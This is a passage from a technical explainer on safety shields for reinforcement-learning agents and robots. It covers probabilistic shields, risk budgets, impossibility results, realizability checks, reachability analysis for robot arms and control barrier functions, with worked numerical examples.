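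A detail can be left out of the model only if it has no effect on safety. If the parcels are heavy enough to lengthen the braking distance, the model must include the number left on board. A designer who doesn't want to track the load can instead assume the longest possible braking distance at all times. A model this coarse is acceptable as long as it includes everything the real robot could do, but an empty robot will have to brake earlier than necessary.

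Even a model restricted to safety can grow quickly as robots are added. If one robot has 100 states, two have 10,000 combined states and three have a million. Solving the model can then take too long, even if the time needed is only linear in the size of the graph. The PAC-MAN model was too large to solve at once, so Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead and split the work into many smaller models of about a million states each. Their largest maze took about six hours on one processor core.

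Limits on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, make a shield harder to compute. Cano and colleagues describe a vehicle only by its position, so checking a speed limit requires two successive positions, an acceleration limit three, and a jerk limit four. The number of possible sequences multiplies with each extra position. To reduce the work, they solve first for the limits that need fewer positions and discard any sequence that breaks those limits or makes breaking them unavoidable. In one test on a grid of about 540 by 120 cells, this removed almost 90% of the candidates and produced a shield in 24 seconds, while solving for all the limits together took more than a minute. When there was little to discard, the two methods took similar times.

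## What can a shield promise when outcomes are random?

An absolute shield blocks every action that could make a violation unavoidable, however unlikely that is. In many real systems this would block every action, because motors and sensors occasionally fail, and a drone could always collide with an aircraft that flies erratically. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that assuming sensors never fail is too optimistic, while assuming they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. A probabilistic shield uses the probability of each outcome and allows a risk of violation up to a stated threshold.

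### The least possible risk

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, which the shield can't know. The usual solution is to assume that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. Let x_h(*s*) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within *h* steps, starting from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is unsafe. For any other state, x₀(*s*) = 0 and

x_h(*s*) = min over *a* of Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · x_{h−1}(*s*′),

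where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The sum is the least risk after action *a*, and the minimum belongs to the safest action. A program calculates the values for *h* = 1, then *h* = 2 and so on.

Suppose each move on the slippery floor carries the braking robot one extra cell with probability 0.1. At (5, 3), a braking robot crashes only if it slips on both of its remaining moves, so the least risk is 0.01. At (4, 3), one slip is enough to cause a crash, so the least risk is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. We can calculate the least risk in the other states the same way.

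| Speed | Crash certain | Least crash risk between 0 and 1 | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Distance 1 | 0.1 at distance 2 | 3 or more |
| 3 | Distance 1–3 | 0.19 at 4, 0.01 at 5 | 6 or more |
| 4 | Distance 1–6 | 0.271 at 7, 0.028 at 8, 0.001 at 9 | 10 or more |

Now suppose the robot is at (8, 3) and the policy proposes to hold its speed. The robot reaches (5, 3) with probability 0.9 and (4, 3) with probability 0.1, so the least risk after holding is

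0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.028.

Braking at once carries no risk, and accelerating makes a crash certain. The absolute shield allows only braking. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.05 also allows the robot to hold its speed.

Koenighofer and colleagues show how this extra freedom can help in a test with a delivery drone, which the wind pushes off course with probability 0.05 in each cell. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings. A shield with a threshold of zero forced it to fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 over the next 20 steps, the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training.

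The 20 steps are the shield's horizon. If every step carries some small risk, a violation will eventually happen with probability 1, so over an unlimited time no action would meet the threshold. The designer can set the horizon to the length of the mission or the life of the battery. Jansen and colleagues also argue for a short horizon because errors in an approximate model accumulate over time. But a shield with a short horizon can miss dangers further ahead. In their smallest PAC-MAN maze, with one ghost, a shield with a ten-step horizon raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In their largest maze, with four ghosts, the player won no games with or without the shield. Ten steps were too few to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player.

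If a shield allows some risk, the agent can also leave the winning region, which here is the set of states with at least one action under the threshold. When the robot holds its speed at (8, 3), it has a one in ten chance of ending up at (4, 3), where even braking carries a risk of 0.19. The shield can then only fall back on the least risky action.

### Small risks add up

Suppose a delivery round takes the robot along 25 corridors, and in each one it holds its speed at (8, 3) and then brakes. Each approach has a crash probability of 0.028, which is within the threshold of 0.05, so the shield allows all of them. The probability of at least one crash is 1 − 0.972²⁵, or about 0.51.

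A longer horizon doesn't help, even if it covers the whole round. The lowest risk after holding in the first corridor is still 0.028, because the calculation assumes that the robot will brake early in the other 24. The shield makes the same assumption in the second corridor, after the robot has already taken one risk, and again in the third. The threshold therefore limits the risk of one decision followed by early braking in every later corridor, but a robot that takes a risk in every corridor never brakes early.

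The designer could divide the overall limit by the number of decisions. If no decision may add more than 0.0005 to the least risk, 100 decisions can add at most 0.05. This is sound, but it would stop the robot from holding its speed at (8, 3) even once per round, although doing so once is well within the overall limit.

Koenighofer and colleagues give an example in which a policy meets the overall limit if it takes a risky action at most once. A shield could forbid the action altogether, but in other models this can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. It could allow the action only if the agent hasn't taken it before, but such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they penalise the agent for risks that turned out well. Koenighofer and colleagues prefer to allow the action whenever the agent could still meet the limit from its current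 state, but they acknowledge that an agent can then take the risk at every step and exceed the limit.

The shields of Jansen and colleagues compare an action with the best alternative. An action is allowed if

δ × (least risk after the action) ≤ (least risk after the safest action),

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1, an action may be up to ten times as risky as the safest one. They chose a relative rule because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed threshold would block them all.

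On the slippery floor, this rule is sometimes too strict and sometimes far too lax. At (8, 3) braking has no risk, and ten times zero is zero, so the shield blocks holding. At (4, 3) braking has a risk of 0.19, and ten times that is more than 1, so the shield allows every action, including accelerating into the wall. A larger δ would prevent this, and the designer can change δ while the agent is running, but no value between 0 and 1 bounds the risk of a whole episode. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a violation can be high after a series of bad choices. They also consider judging each action on the assumption that the agent will take the riskiest actions afterwards. That would give a guarantee, but it could leave the agent with no permitted action.

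### Why no shield can have both guarantees

An absolute shield has both correctness and minimum interference. With a risk limit, the natural equivalents are that every shielded policy stays within the limit, and that the shield doesn't change any policy that would have stayed within it anyway. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can have both properties in every system.

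Their proof uses a model with only five states. To make it concrete, imagine a robot in a lift that stops at the first or second floor with equal probability. Each floor has a safe route and a route on which the robot is certain to fall. The limit on the probability of a fall is 0.5, which is absurdly high but keeps the arithmetic simple. Consider three policies:

| Policy | First floor | Second floor | Probability of a fall |
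|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dangerous route | Safe route | 0.5 |
| B | Safe route | Dangerous route | 0.5 |
| C | Dangerous route | Dangerous route | 1 |

Policies A and B are within the limit, so the shield must not interfere with them. Suppose the lift stops at the first floor and the robot heads for the dangerous route. The robot may be following A or C, and the shield can't distinguish the two because they differ only in what they would have done on the second floor. It has to let the robot continue, because stopping it could interfere with A. If the lift stops at the second floor instead, the shield has to let the robot continue because it may be following B. The shield therefore never interferes with C, under which the robot always falls.

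The proof extends to other limits if the first step can also end immediately in a fall or in safety, with probabilities chosen so that taking the dangerous route on one floor stays within the limit but taking it on both exceeds it. The proof doesn't work for a limit of zero, because taking the dangerous route on either floor already exceeds that limit, so the shield can block the route without knowing the rest of the policy.

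More computing power and better algorithms can't remove this obstacle. A policy's risk depends on what it might do in every situation that chance could produce. A shield observes only the situations that arise in one run, so it has to rely on some assumption about the rest.

### Assuming the best or the worst

Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy would have been as safe as possible wherever chance didn't take it. The shield keeps a running total of the risk taken so far:

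Σ (probability of the path up to step *k*) × (least risk after choice *k* − least risk before it).

The optimistic shield allows the policy's choices until the total would exceed the limit minus the least risk at the start. After that, it allows only the safest actions. It never interferes with a policy that is within the limit. But its safety guarantee is weak, because it ensures only that *some* policy within the limit would have made the same choices along the observed path. In the lift example, either dangerous route adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the limit, so the shield lets policy C fall every time.

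Weighting by path probability can also make this shield stop intervening over time. In the example with 25 corridors and an overall limit of 0.05, the first fast approach adds 0.028. If the robot makes all three moves without slipping, the path so far has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729, so the second fast approach adds about 0.020. The third would push the total to 0.063, so the shield blocks it. If the robot instead slips once in the first corridor but still stops in time, that path has a probability of only 0.081. The second approach then adds about 0.002 and later ones add even less, so the total never reaches 0.05 and the shield never intervenes again, however many corridors follow.

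The pessimistic shield treats the policy as if it would act as recklessly as possible in every situation the shield hasn't observed. It adds up how much safer the policy has been than the most reckless one, and permits risky actions only once the total is large enough to guarantee that the overall risk stays within the limit. But in the lift example, the shield blocks the dangerous route on both floors, so it interferes with A and B although both are within the limit. In the experiments of Heck and colleagues, it allowed practically the same actions as an absolute shield.

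### Allowing as much as possible

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They keep every policy within the limit, but allowing any additional policy would break it. In the lift example, one saturated shield allows the dangerous route only on the first floor and another allows it only on the second. Infinitely many others allow it with probability up to *p* on the first floor and up to 1 − *p* on the second. None of them is best for every policy, so the designer has to choose which safe policies to favour, whereas an absolute shield has a single least restrictive solution.

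Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that computes one. Their practical method works toward such a shield in steps. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's choices, each stored with the history that led to it. For each entry, it calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. If that risk is within the limit, the method adds the choice to those the shield allows. The risk therefore stays within the limit at every stage. The order of the log matters, because allowing one choice may raise the risk too much for a later one to be allowed.

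An offline shield uses a log from earlier runs. An online shield starts without a log and updates itself after every episode. It blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it from the next episode on. Allowing the choice immediately would break the guarantee, because the shield must fix which risks it will allow before random outcomes determine where they arise. In the lift example, a shield that skipped this delay would allow the dangerous route on whichever floor the robot happened to be, since one such route always fits within the limit. Policy C would then fall every time.

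### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four models, ranging from a corridor with 15 states to a drone task with about 87,000. One is a power-management problem in which a device must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. An agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479. The table gives this probability with each shield, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

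| Shield | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) |
| Relative rule of Jansen and colleagues | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) | 0 (77%) |
| Additive variant of that rule | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) |
| Optimistic* | 0.165 (100%) | 0.161 (100%) | 0.165 (100%) |
| Offline | 0.010 (79%) | 0.050 (85%) | 0.097 (91%) |
| Online* | 0.010 (79%) | 0.047 (84%) | 0.062 (87%) |

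The relative rule blocked all risk because the device always had a risk-free alternative at the start, as the robot does at (8, 3). The additive variant, which limits the difference between two risks instead of their ratio, allowed every choice, so the risk stayed at 0.479.

The rows with an asterisk come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, and the others from exact calculations on the model. The optimistic shield also allowed every choice, yet its measured risk is only about a third of 0.479, probably because the simulations miss many failures that come after step 50. The online shield's figures may be too low for the same reason, so the offline shield is the fairer comparison with the older rules. It stayed within all three limits.

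In the small slippery corridor, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 0.125. The absolute shield allowed only 2% of its choices. This agent was already safe under a limit of 0.2, and with that limit the offline shield allowed 97% of its choices, while the additive variant allowed 74%. In a few other tests with the same limit, the additive variant blocked less than the new shields and still met the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that it will meet the limit.

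The new shields need more data and memory. Heck and colleagues built the offline shields from a million steps of the agent's behaviour, but about 40,000 steps usually gave the agent nearly as much freedom. The online shield answered roughly 700 queries per second in the slowest model, which is fast enough for many robots, and none of the shields needed more than 500 megabytes. A version that uses only the present state worked as well in the power-management problem but blocked far more than necessary in several others. All of these shields require the exact transition probabilities.

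### Declaring a risk budget

The proof with the lift depends on the shield not knowing what the policy would do on the other floor. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by making the agent supply that information. The paper builds on *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which requires a fully known model.

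The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the overall limit. Whenever it chooses an action, it also declares a budget for each state that might come next. The shield checks that each of these budgets is no lower than the minimum possible risk from that state, and that their average, weighted by the probabilities of the states, does not exceed the present budget. If the agent chooses randomly between actions, the average is also weighted by the probabilities of those actions. When the agent reaches the next state, the budget it declared for that state becomes its present budget.

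In the lift, the initial budget is 0.5. Policy A declares a budget of 1 for the first floor and 0 for the second, which averages 0.5. Policy B declares the reverse. Policy C needs a budget of 1 on both floors, which averages 1, so the shield rejects this declaration before the lift moves. If the agent declares A's budgets and then heads for the dangerous route on the second floor, its budget there is 0, so the shield stops it.

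The general proof starts from the fact that the average budget can never grow from one step to the next. An unsafe state has a least risk of 1, so it always needs a budget of 1. The probability of reaching an unsafe state therefore can't exceed the initial budget. The agent never runs out of permitted actions, because its budget always covers the safest one. Conversely, an agent following any policy within the limit can declare that policy's true risk from each next state as the budget, and these declarations always pass the shield's check. The shield is therefore sound, since it allows only policies within the limit, and optimal, since the best of those policies remains available.

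This is consistent with the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues. Their shield receives only the history and the proposed choice, so on the first floor it gets identical inputs from A and C. Declared budgets make those inputs differ. The second guarantee is also weaker here, because Heck and colleagues require the shield to leave every safe policy alone, whereas this shield does so only if the policy's declarations are suitable. If policy A declares 0.5 for each floor, the shield will let it take the dangerous route with a probability of at most 0.5, even though A is within the limit. The agent has to learn where it will need its budget, which is as hard as knowing its own future risk.

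In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a fixed rule to divide the risk budget instead of letting the agent do it. The rule gave each next state its least possible risk plus an equal share of whatever remained. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.05 for its whole round. Holding speed at (8, 3) uses 0.028, so if the robot stops without slipping, it has 0.022 left. That isn't enough to hold speed with certainty in the next corridor. The robot can either brake at once or hold speed with a probability of up to 0.022/0.028, about 79%, which uses up the rest of the budget. The risk over all 25 corridors stays within 0.05. The fixed rule is always safe, but it may assign budget to states where the agent has no use for it, so it may rule out the best safe policy.

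### When the probabilities are estimates

Engineers rarely know the probability that a robot will slip. Suppose the true probability is still 0.1, but the robot slips only once in 20 test moves. The obvious estimate, called a point estimate, is then 0.05. At the true probability, 39% of such 20-move tests would produce at most one slip. Holding at (8, 3) leads to a crash if the robot slips on at least two of its three moves, which has a probability of 3*q*² − 2*q*³ for a slip probability of *q*. With *q* = 0.05 this is about 0.007, so a shield with a limit of 0.02 would allow the robot to hold there, although the true risk is 0.028.

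Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimate with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. The shield uses the worst probabilities in these ranges. For one slip in 20 moves, the 95% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.249. With *q* = 0.249 the crash risk is about 0.16, so the shield blocks holding under a limit of 0.02 and also under a limit of 0.05, where holding is acceptable. After 200 slips in 2,000 moves, the upper end of the interval is about 0.114 and the worst-case risk is about 0.036. The shield now correctly allows holding under the limit of 0.05 and blocks it under 0.02.

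Each transition in the model needs its own interval, and all the intervals have to be right at once. With 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have an error probability of only 0.00005. The final guarantee therefore involves two probabilities, the chance of a violation and the confidence that this chance is within the limit. In the 5% of cases that 95% confidence leaves out, at least one interval may be wrong and the limit may not hold. For a disaster that should happen less than once in a million episodes, 95% is far too low, so the designer has to require more confidence and collect more samples.

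Samples alone also can't show that an outcome is impossible. A robot that has never skidded sideways in 1,000 moves might still do so once in 10,000. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which outcomes are possible, or that every possible outcome has at least some known minimum probability. If this minimum is one in a million, the tester needs about three million samples of a single action in a single state to be 95% confident of having seen a given possible outcome. For rare failures, listing the possible outcomes from engineering knowledge is more realistic.

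They tested the method on six simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. In one PAC-MAN task, the limit on the probability of being caught was 0.05. The shields with confidence intervals stayed within the limits in all the tests. With few samples, they earned less reward than a shield built from the true probabilities, and in a slippery version of PAC-MAN the intervals were too wide to build a shield. With more samples, their reward came close to that of the shield built from the true probabilities. Shields built on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the limits at small and moderate sample sizes.

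Each safety evaluation used only 15 episodes. If the true rate of being caught were 10%, twice the limit, 15 episodes would still show no violation about a fifth of the time. The evidence that the interval-based shields are safe therefore comes mainly from the proof. The experiments are more convincing evidence that the point-estimate shields fail, because a violation can be observed directly and the explanation is simple.

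*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) address related settings. A further difficulty arises when a shield keeps updating itself from the same data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates the region of states from which a system can probably stay safe for a given number of steps. The states can be continuous, as long as the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features. If the designer fixes a region in advance, the method gives a confidence level for the result. But the algorithm searches for a region, and a search that reuses its data can settle on one that looks safe only because of chance patterns in that data. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore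 say that the confidence level doesn't automatically cover the region the search returns, or the later updates. They describe the complete procedure as a practical template, which needs a separate check before anyone can rely on its stated probability.

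## How are shields built for robots with continuous states and actions?

The shields described so far mostly rely on a finite model, but most robots have no finite list of states. The navigation robot of Kim and colleagues measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 23 directions. Dividing each distance into only ten bands would give 10²³ combinations of readings, before counting the robot's position, heading or goal. Its actions, a forward speed and a turning speed at each step, are also continuous. A coarse enough grid would fit into memory, but the shield would have to treat every point in a cell as being as dangerous as the worst one, so it would block many harmless actions.

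Engineers have three main ways to build a shield without listing every state in a table. They can write the safety rules as formulas over real numbers, check before each move that the robot could still stop afterwards, or describe the safe region with a single function.

### Rules over real numbers

Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent on a line. Its position *x* is between 0 and 1, and an action *a* between −1 and 1 moves it to *x* + *a*. It must never go below zero, so the rule is

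G(0 < *x* ≤ 1 → not *a* < −*x*).

The shield puts the measured position and the proposed action into this formula. If the formula is false, the shield uses a solver to find an action that makes it true. Suppose the agent is at 0.3 and proposes −0.5. The solver may return any permitted action, such as 0.6, which would send the agent in the opposite direction. An optimiser can instead return −0.3, the permitted action closest to the one proposed.

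This agent can always stand still, so it never runs out of safe actions. With several rules, that is no longer obvious. A specification is realizable if a permitted action exists in every situation that can arise. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, show how two harmless-looking rules can fail this test. The environment chooses an integer *x* at each step and the agent responds with an integer *y*:

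- If *x* is below 2, the next *y* must be above 1.
- If *x* is 2 or more, the present *y* must be below *x*.

If *x* is always 5, the agent can obey both rules by always choosing 3. But if the environment chooses 1 and then 2, the agent's second number must be above 1 and below 2, and no integer is. If *y* could be any real number, 1.5 would work, and the specification would be realizable.

Checking every *x* individually would never end. Boolean abstraction avoids this by replacing each comparison with a true-or-false variable and working out which combinations are possible. In the example, the integers *x* fall into three groups: below 2, exactly 2, and above 2. When *x* is exactly 2, the agent can make "*y* > 1" true or "*y* < *x*" true, but not both. The result is a finite game, and *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) passes such games to a standard synthesis tool. *Boolean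 Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)* (2023) proves that, for a broad class of arithmetic, an algorithm can always determine whether a specification is realizable.

When the answer is no, the designer needs to find out why. Rodríguez and colleagues search for the shortest series of environment moves that defeats every response. In one series from their example of a drone in wind, the wind is too strong whatever the drone does. In another, the wind reverses direction from one step to the next, which real wind wouldn't do, so the designer can exclude it from the specification. On 16 test specifications, searching for a fixed series of up to 100 moves took 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. When the environment's moves could depend on the agent's, the search rarely got beyond 20 steps.

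### A robot that navigates by lidar

Kim and colleagues used realizability to build a shield for a robot that has to reach a target in an unfamiliar room. Each episode starts with the robot, the target and some rectangular obstacles in random positions. The robot has no map, only its own position and heading, the target's position, and readings from a lidar, a laser scanner whose 23 rays cover the full circle around it. After 500 episodes of training with PPO, the unshielded policy succeeded in 98.1% of episodes and collided in 1.2%.

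At each step, the robot turns and then moves in a straight line, and the shield has rules for both. It forbids any right turn if the reading on any ray is at or below that ray's threshold. Kim and colleagues calculate the thresholds from the area the robot's body sweeps in its largest possible right turn. The rule is cautious because it might block a smaller turn that would have been safe. Left turns have the same kind of rule.

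The rule for moving forward uses the robot's width *W*, the reading *l* on a ray, and the ray's angle θ after the turn, measured from the line across the robot. The ray meets the obstacle at a point *l*|cos θ| to the side and *l*|sin θ| ahead. If

*l*|cos θ| ≤ *W*/2,

the obstacle is in the robot's path, and the forward movement *a* must satisfy

*a* + *H* < *l*|sin θ|,

where *H* allows for the lidar's position on the robot. Suppose the robot is 40 centimetres wide, *H* is 10 centimetres, and a ray at 80 degrees gives a reading of one metre. The obstacle is then 17 centimetres to the side and 98 centimetres ahead, so the robot must move less than 88 centimetres. A one-metre reading at 60 degrees puts the obstacle 50 centimetres to the side, so the robot will pass it. The rule has to hold for every ray that points forward, and a similar rule covers moving backward.

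Kim and colleagues tested the shield on five policies. Two were fully trained, and two were "moderate" versions saved partway through training. The fifth was Expert A without its lidar readings, although the shield still received them. The table gives the success rate followed by the collision rate, averaged over 500 runs. Most of the remaining episodes timed out.

| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with closest safe action |
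|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87% / 3% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 92% / 0% |
| Expert B | 88% / 3% | 87% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 90% / 0% |
| Moderate A | 77% / 1% | 76% / 0% | 79% / 0% | 80% / 0% |
| Moderate B | 85% / 4% | 85% / 0% | 87% / 0% | 87% / 0% |
| Expert A without lidar | 22% / 78% | 40% / 0% | 47% / 1% | 69% / 1% |

Even without a shield, the experts did worse here than the 98.1% and 1.2% reported after training, so the fair comparison is between the table's columns.

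The collision rules eliminated collisions for all five policies, but they barely changed the success rates of the four that could use the lidar. Many crashes became timeouts, because the robot moved back and forth in front of an obstacle. A policy that drives at an obstacle will usually do so again after the shield moves the robot slightly, because its observation has hardly changed. The fifth policy, which could not use the lidar, still failed to reach the target in 60% of episodes.

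To break these loops, Kim and colleagues had the shield store the robot's recent positions, headings and actions, each rounded to a cell in a grid. An added rule forbids the robot from repeating an action in the same place while the earlier one is still in memory. Rules about the past can make realizability impossible to decide, because a formula may refer back without limit. Kim and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the present state and action fully determine the next values of the variables in the rule. The designer can then rewrite the rule to refer to where an action will take the robot, which requires a deterministic model of the relevant movements.

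In the last column, an optimiser chooses the safe turn closest to the one the policy proposed. This raised the success rate of the policy without lidar from 47% to 69%, a much larger gain than the loop rule gave. For the other policies, it added at most two percentage points. The shield probably has to correct the policy without lidar far more often, so the choice of replacement turn matters more for that policy.

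That policy still collided in about 1% of episodes with the full shield. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles the lidar misses, and say that more rays would prevent them. With 23 rays, neighbouring rays are about 16 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of 27 centimetres at one metre. The corner of an obstacle can fit into that gap, so the robot can hit it even when every lidar reading satisfies the rules. The realizability proof shows that some action always obeys the rules, but not that the rules cover every obstacle. The shield has the same gaps between rays with the other four policies. Each had no collisions in 500 runs, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.6%.

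The second test, Particle World, had no such blind spots because the shield receives the positions of all four simulated agents. The agents cross to opposite sides of a map and have to keep a minimum distance from one another. Agents that had not been trained to avoid each other collided in 34% to 47% of episodes without the shield. The shield prevented every collision and raised their success rates from 53–66% to 93–97%.

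### Five hundred tests and one proof

The loop rule can leave the robot with no permitted action, because each remembered step excludes part of the action range. Kim and colleagues ran the shield with different settings and counted the episodes in which it found no safe action.

| Steps in memory | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 of 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 of 500 | 6 of 500 | 0 |
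| 100 | 336 of 500 | 30 of 500 | 0 |

With few cells, each remembered action rules out a large part of the range, so the robot quickly runs out of allowed actions. The offline check proved that a specification with a memory of 100 steps and 30 action cells is not realizable, even though the shield always found an action in 500 episodes. For example, a robot that stayed in one place for long enough could use up every action that the collision rules allow there.

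The check accounted for situations that had not come up in the 500 tests. For their other experiments, Kim and colleagues used a configuration that passed the check.

### Always keeping a stop in reserve

Engineers run the realizability check before the robot starts, and it covers every situation. They can also check one move at a time while the robot is running, if they have a fallback controller that can bring it to a safe stop.

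Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*b*), where *v* is its speed and *b* its braking deceleration, which here gives one metre. The robot is 1.3 metres from the wall, and the policy proposes to hold its speed for the next tenth of a second. This would leave 1.1 metres, enough to stop, so the shield accepts the action and stores a plan to brake from there. The policy then proposes to hold its speed again, which would leave only 0.9 metres. The shield rejects this action and carries out the stored plan, and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall.

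People are harder to plan around than walls because nobody can predict exactly where they will move. Reachability analysis uses limits on speed and other uncertain quantities to calculate everywhere a person or machine could be during a given time. The exact set of positions is usually impossible to compute, so engineers use a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the robot's set and the person's set don't overlap, the robot and the person can't touch during that time.

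Thumm and Althoff, in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, apply this to a simulated robot arm with six joints. The arm has to reach a target position while a person works at the same table. Every 200 milliseconds, the policy proposes new joint positions, and a planner turns them into a path. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield carries out the following check:

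1. It takes the next short piece of the planned path and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a complete stop.
2. It calculates the space that the arm would sweep and all the space that the person could reach before the arm stops.
3. If these don't overlap, the arm follows the next piece of the path, and the shield stores the new braking manoeuvre.
4. If they overlap, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the previous check.

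As with the classical shield, the proof goes one step at a time and applies to any policy. The arm starts at rest, and it moves on only when it has a verified way to stop. The shield doesn't have to compute the set of all safe states. However, its fallback controller can only brake along the planned path, so the shield also rejects actions after which the arm could avoid the person only by swerving.

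Fast braking lets the arm work closer to people. Thumm and Althoff limit normal movements to an acceleration of 2 radians per second squared but allow 10 for emergency stops, when they also let the acceleration change much faster. From a joint's top speed of 2 radians per second, an emergency stop takes about 0.23 seconds under these limits, while a gentle stop takes 1.13 seconds. Thumm and Althoff assume that no part of a person moves faster than 2 metres per second, so a hand could travel about 45 centimetres during the emergency stop and about 2.3 metres during the gentle one. With only gentle stops, the arm would have to stop whenever anyone came near the table.

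With random targets, the unshielded agent collided dangerously with the person in about 20% of episodes, while the shielded agent never did. Both reached the target in about 65% of episodes. The shielded agent timed out in another 25%, mostly because the person was blocking the way, and in the remaining 10% the person walked into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff call these "safe collisions" because their specification only requires that the arm stop before anyone touches it. The person's movements came from a single motion-capture recording, with random changes to its position and starting time, so the tests give little information about whether real people stay within the assumed speed.

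Stopping before every contact can prevent people and robots from working closely together. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows the arm to touch a person if it carries too little energy to injure them. The limit depends on the part of the body and on whether the person could be trapped, since a hand between the arm and the table can't move away when struck. Earlier experiments had found that safe contact forces can be up to 20 times higher when the person is free to move. The shield uses the reachable sets to check whether trapping is possible, and applies the stricter limit if it is.

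Both shields need a reliable measurement of where the person is, with a known maximum error. The newer one also accounts for measurement delay and how far the arm may stray from its planned path. It assumes that people approach the robot at no more than 1.6 metres per second and don't actively move into a harmful contact. If someone stumbles and throws out an arm faster than that, the proof doesn't apply.

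Shields can also compute reachable sets in advance. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes a method that precomputes them for a family of possible movements and picks the safe movement closest to the agent's plan. This is fast at runtime, but the guarantee holds only while the precomputed sets are valid. The method therefore adapts poorly if the robot's contact with objects changes quickly or the model is inaccurate.

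### Control barrier functions

Control engineers often describe the safe region with a function *h* of the state *x*, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. It acts as a safety margin. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers the theory. The function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, the robot has at least one action *u* that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*),

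where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes under that action, and α is a positive constant. (More general versions replace α*h* with other increasing functions of *h*.) The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. At *h* = 0 it can't shrink at all, so a robot that starts in the safe region and always obeys the inequality stays there.

For the robot driving towards the wall, the distance *d* is not a suitable margin by itself. Its rate of change is −*v*, which the robot can't change instantly by braking. A better choice is the distance left over after a full stop, *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). For a moving robot with acceleration *u*, the inequality then becomes

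*u* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1).

At *h* = 0, this requires full braking, *u* = −*b*. Full braking also satisfies the inequality in every other safe state, so the robot always has a permitted action.

Suppose again that *v* and *b* are both 2, and the robot is 2 metres from the wall, so *h* = 1. With α = 1, the robot must brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder, although it still has a metre to spare. With α = 2 it may hold its speed, and with α = 4 it may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. A small α makes the shield intervene early and gently, while a large one lets the robot get closer to the wall before it has to brake hard.

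If the policy's action *u*ₚ breaks the inequality, the shield replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies it. It solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*).

For many robots, d*h*/d*t* depends linearly on the action. The problem is then a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. With a single constraint *c* · *u* ≥ *k*, where *c* is a vector and *k* a number, the answer is

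*u* = *u*ₚ + *c* × max(0, *k* − *c* · *u*ₚ)/‖*c*‖².

If an action already satisfies the constraint, the maximum in the formula is zero and the action stays the same. Otherwise, the formula changes the action just enough to satisfy the constraint. For example, suppose a robot can set its velocity directly and is half a metre from a wall. The policy proposes to move at 1 metre per second towards the wall and 0.6 along it. With α = 1, the speed towards the wall may be at most 0.5 metres per second, so the shield reduces it to 0.5 and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged.

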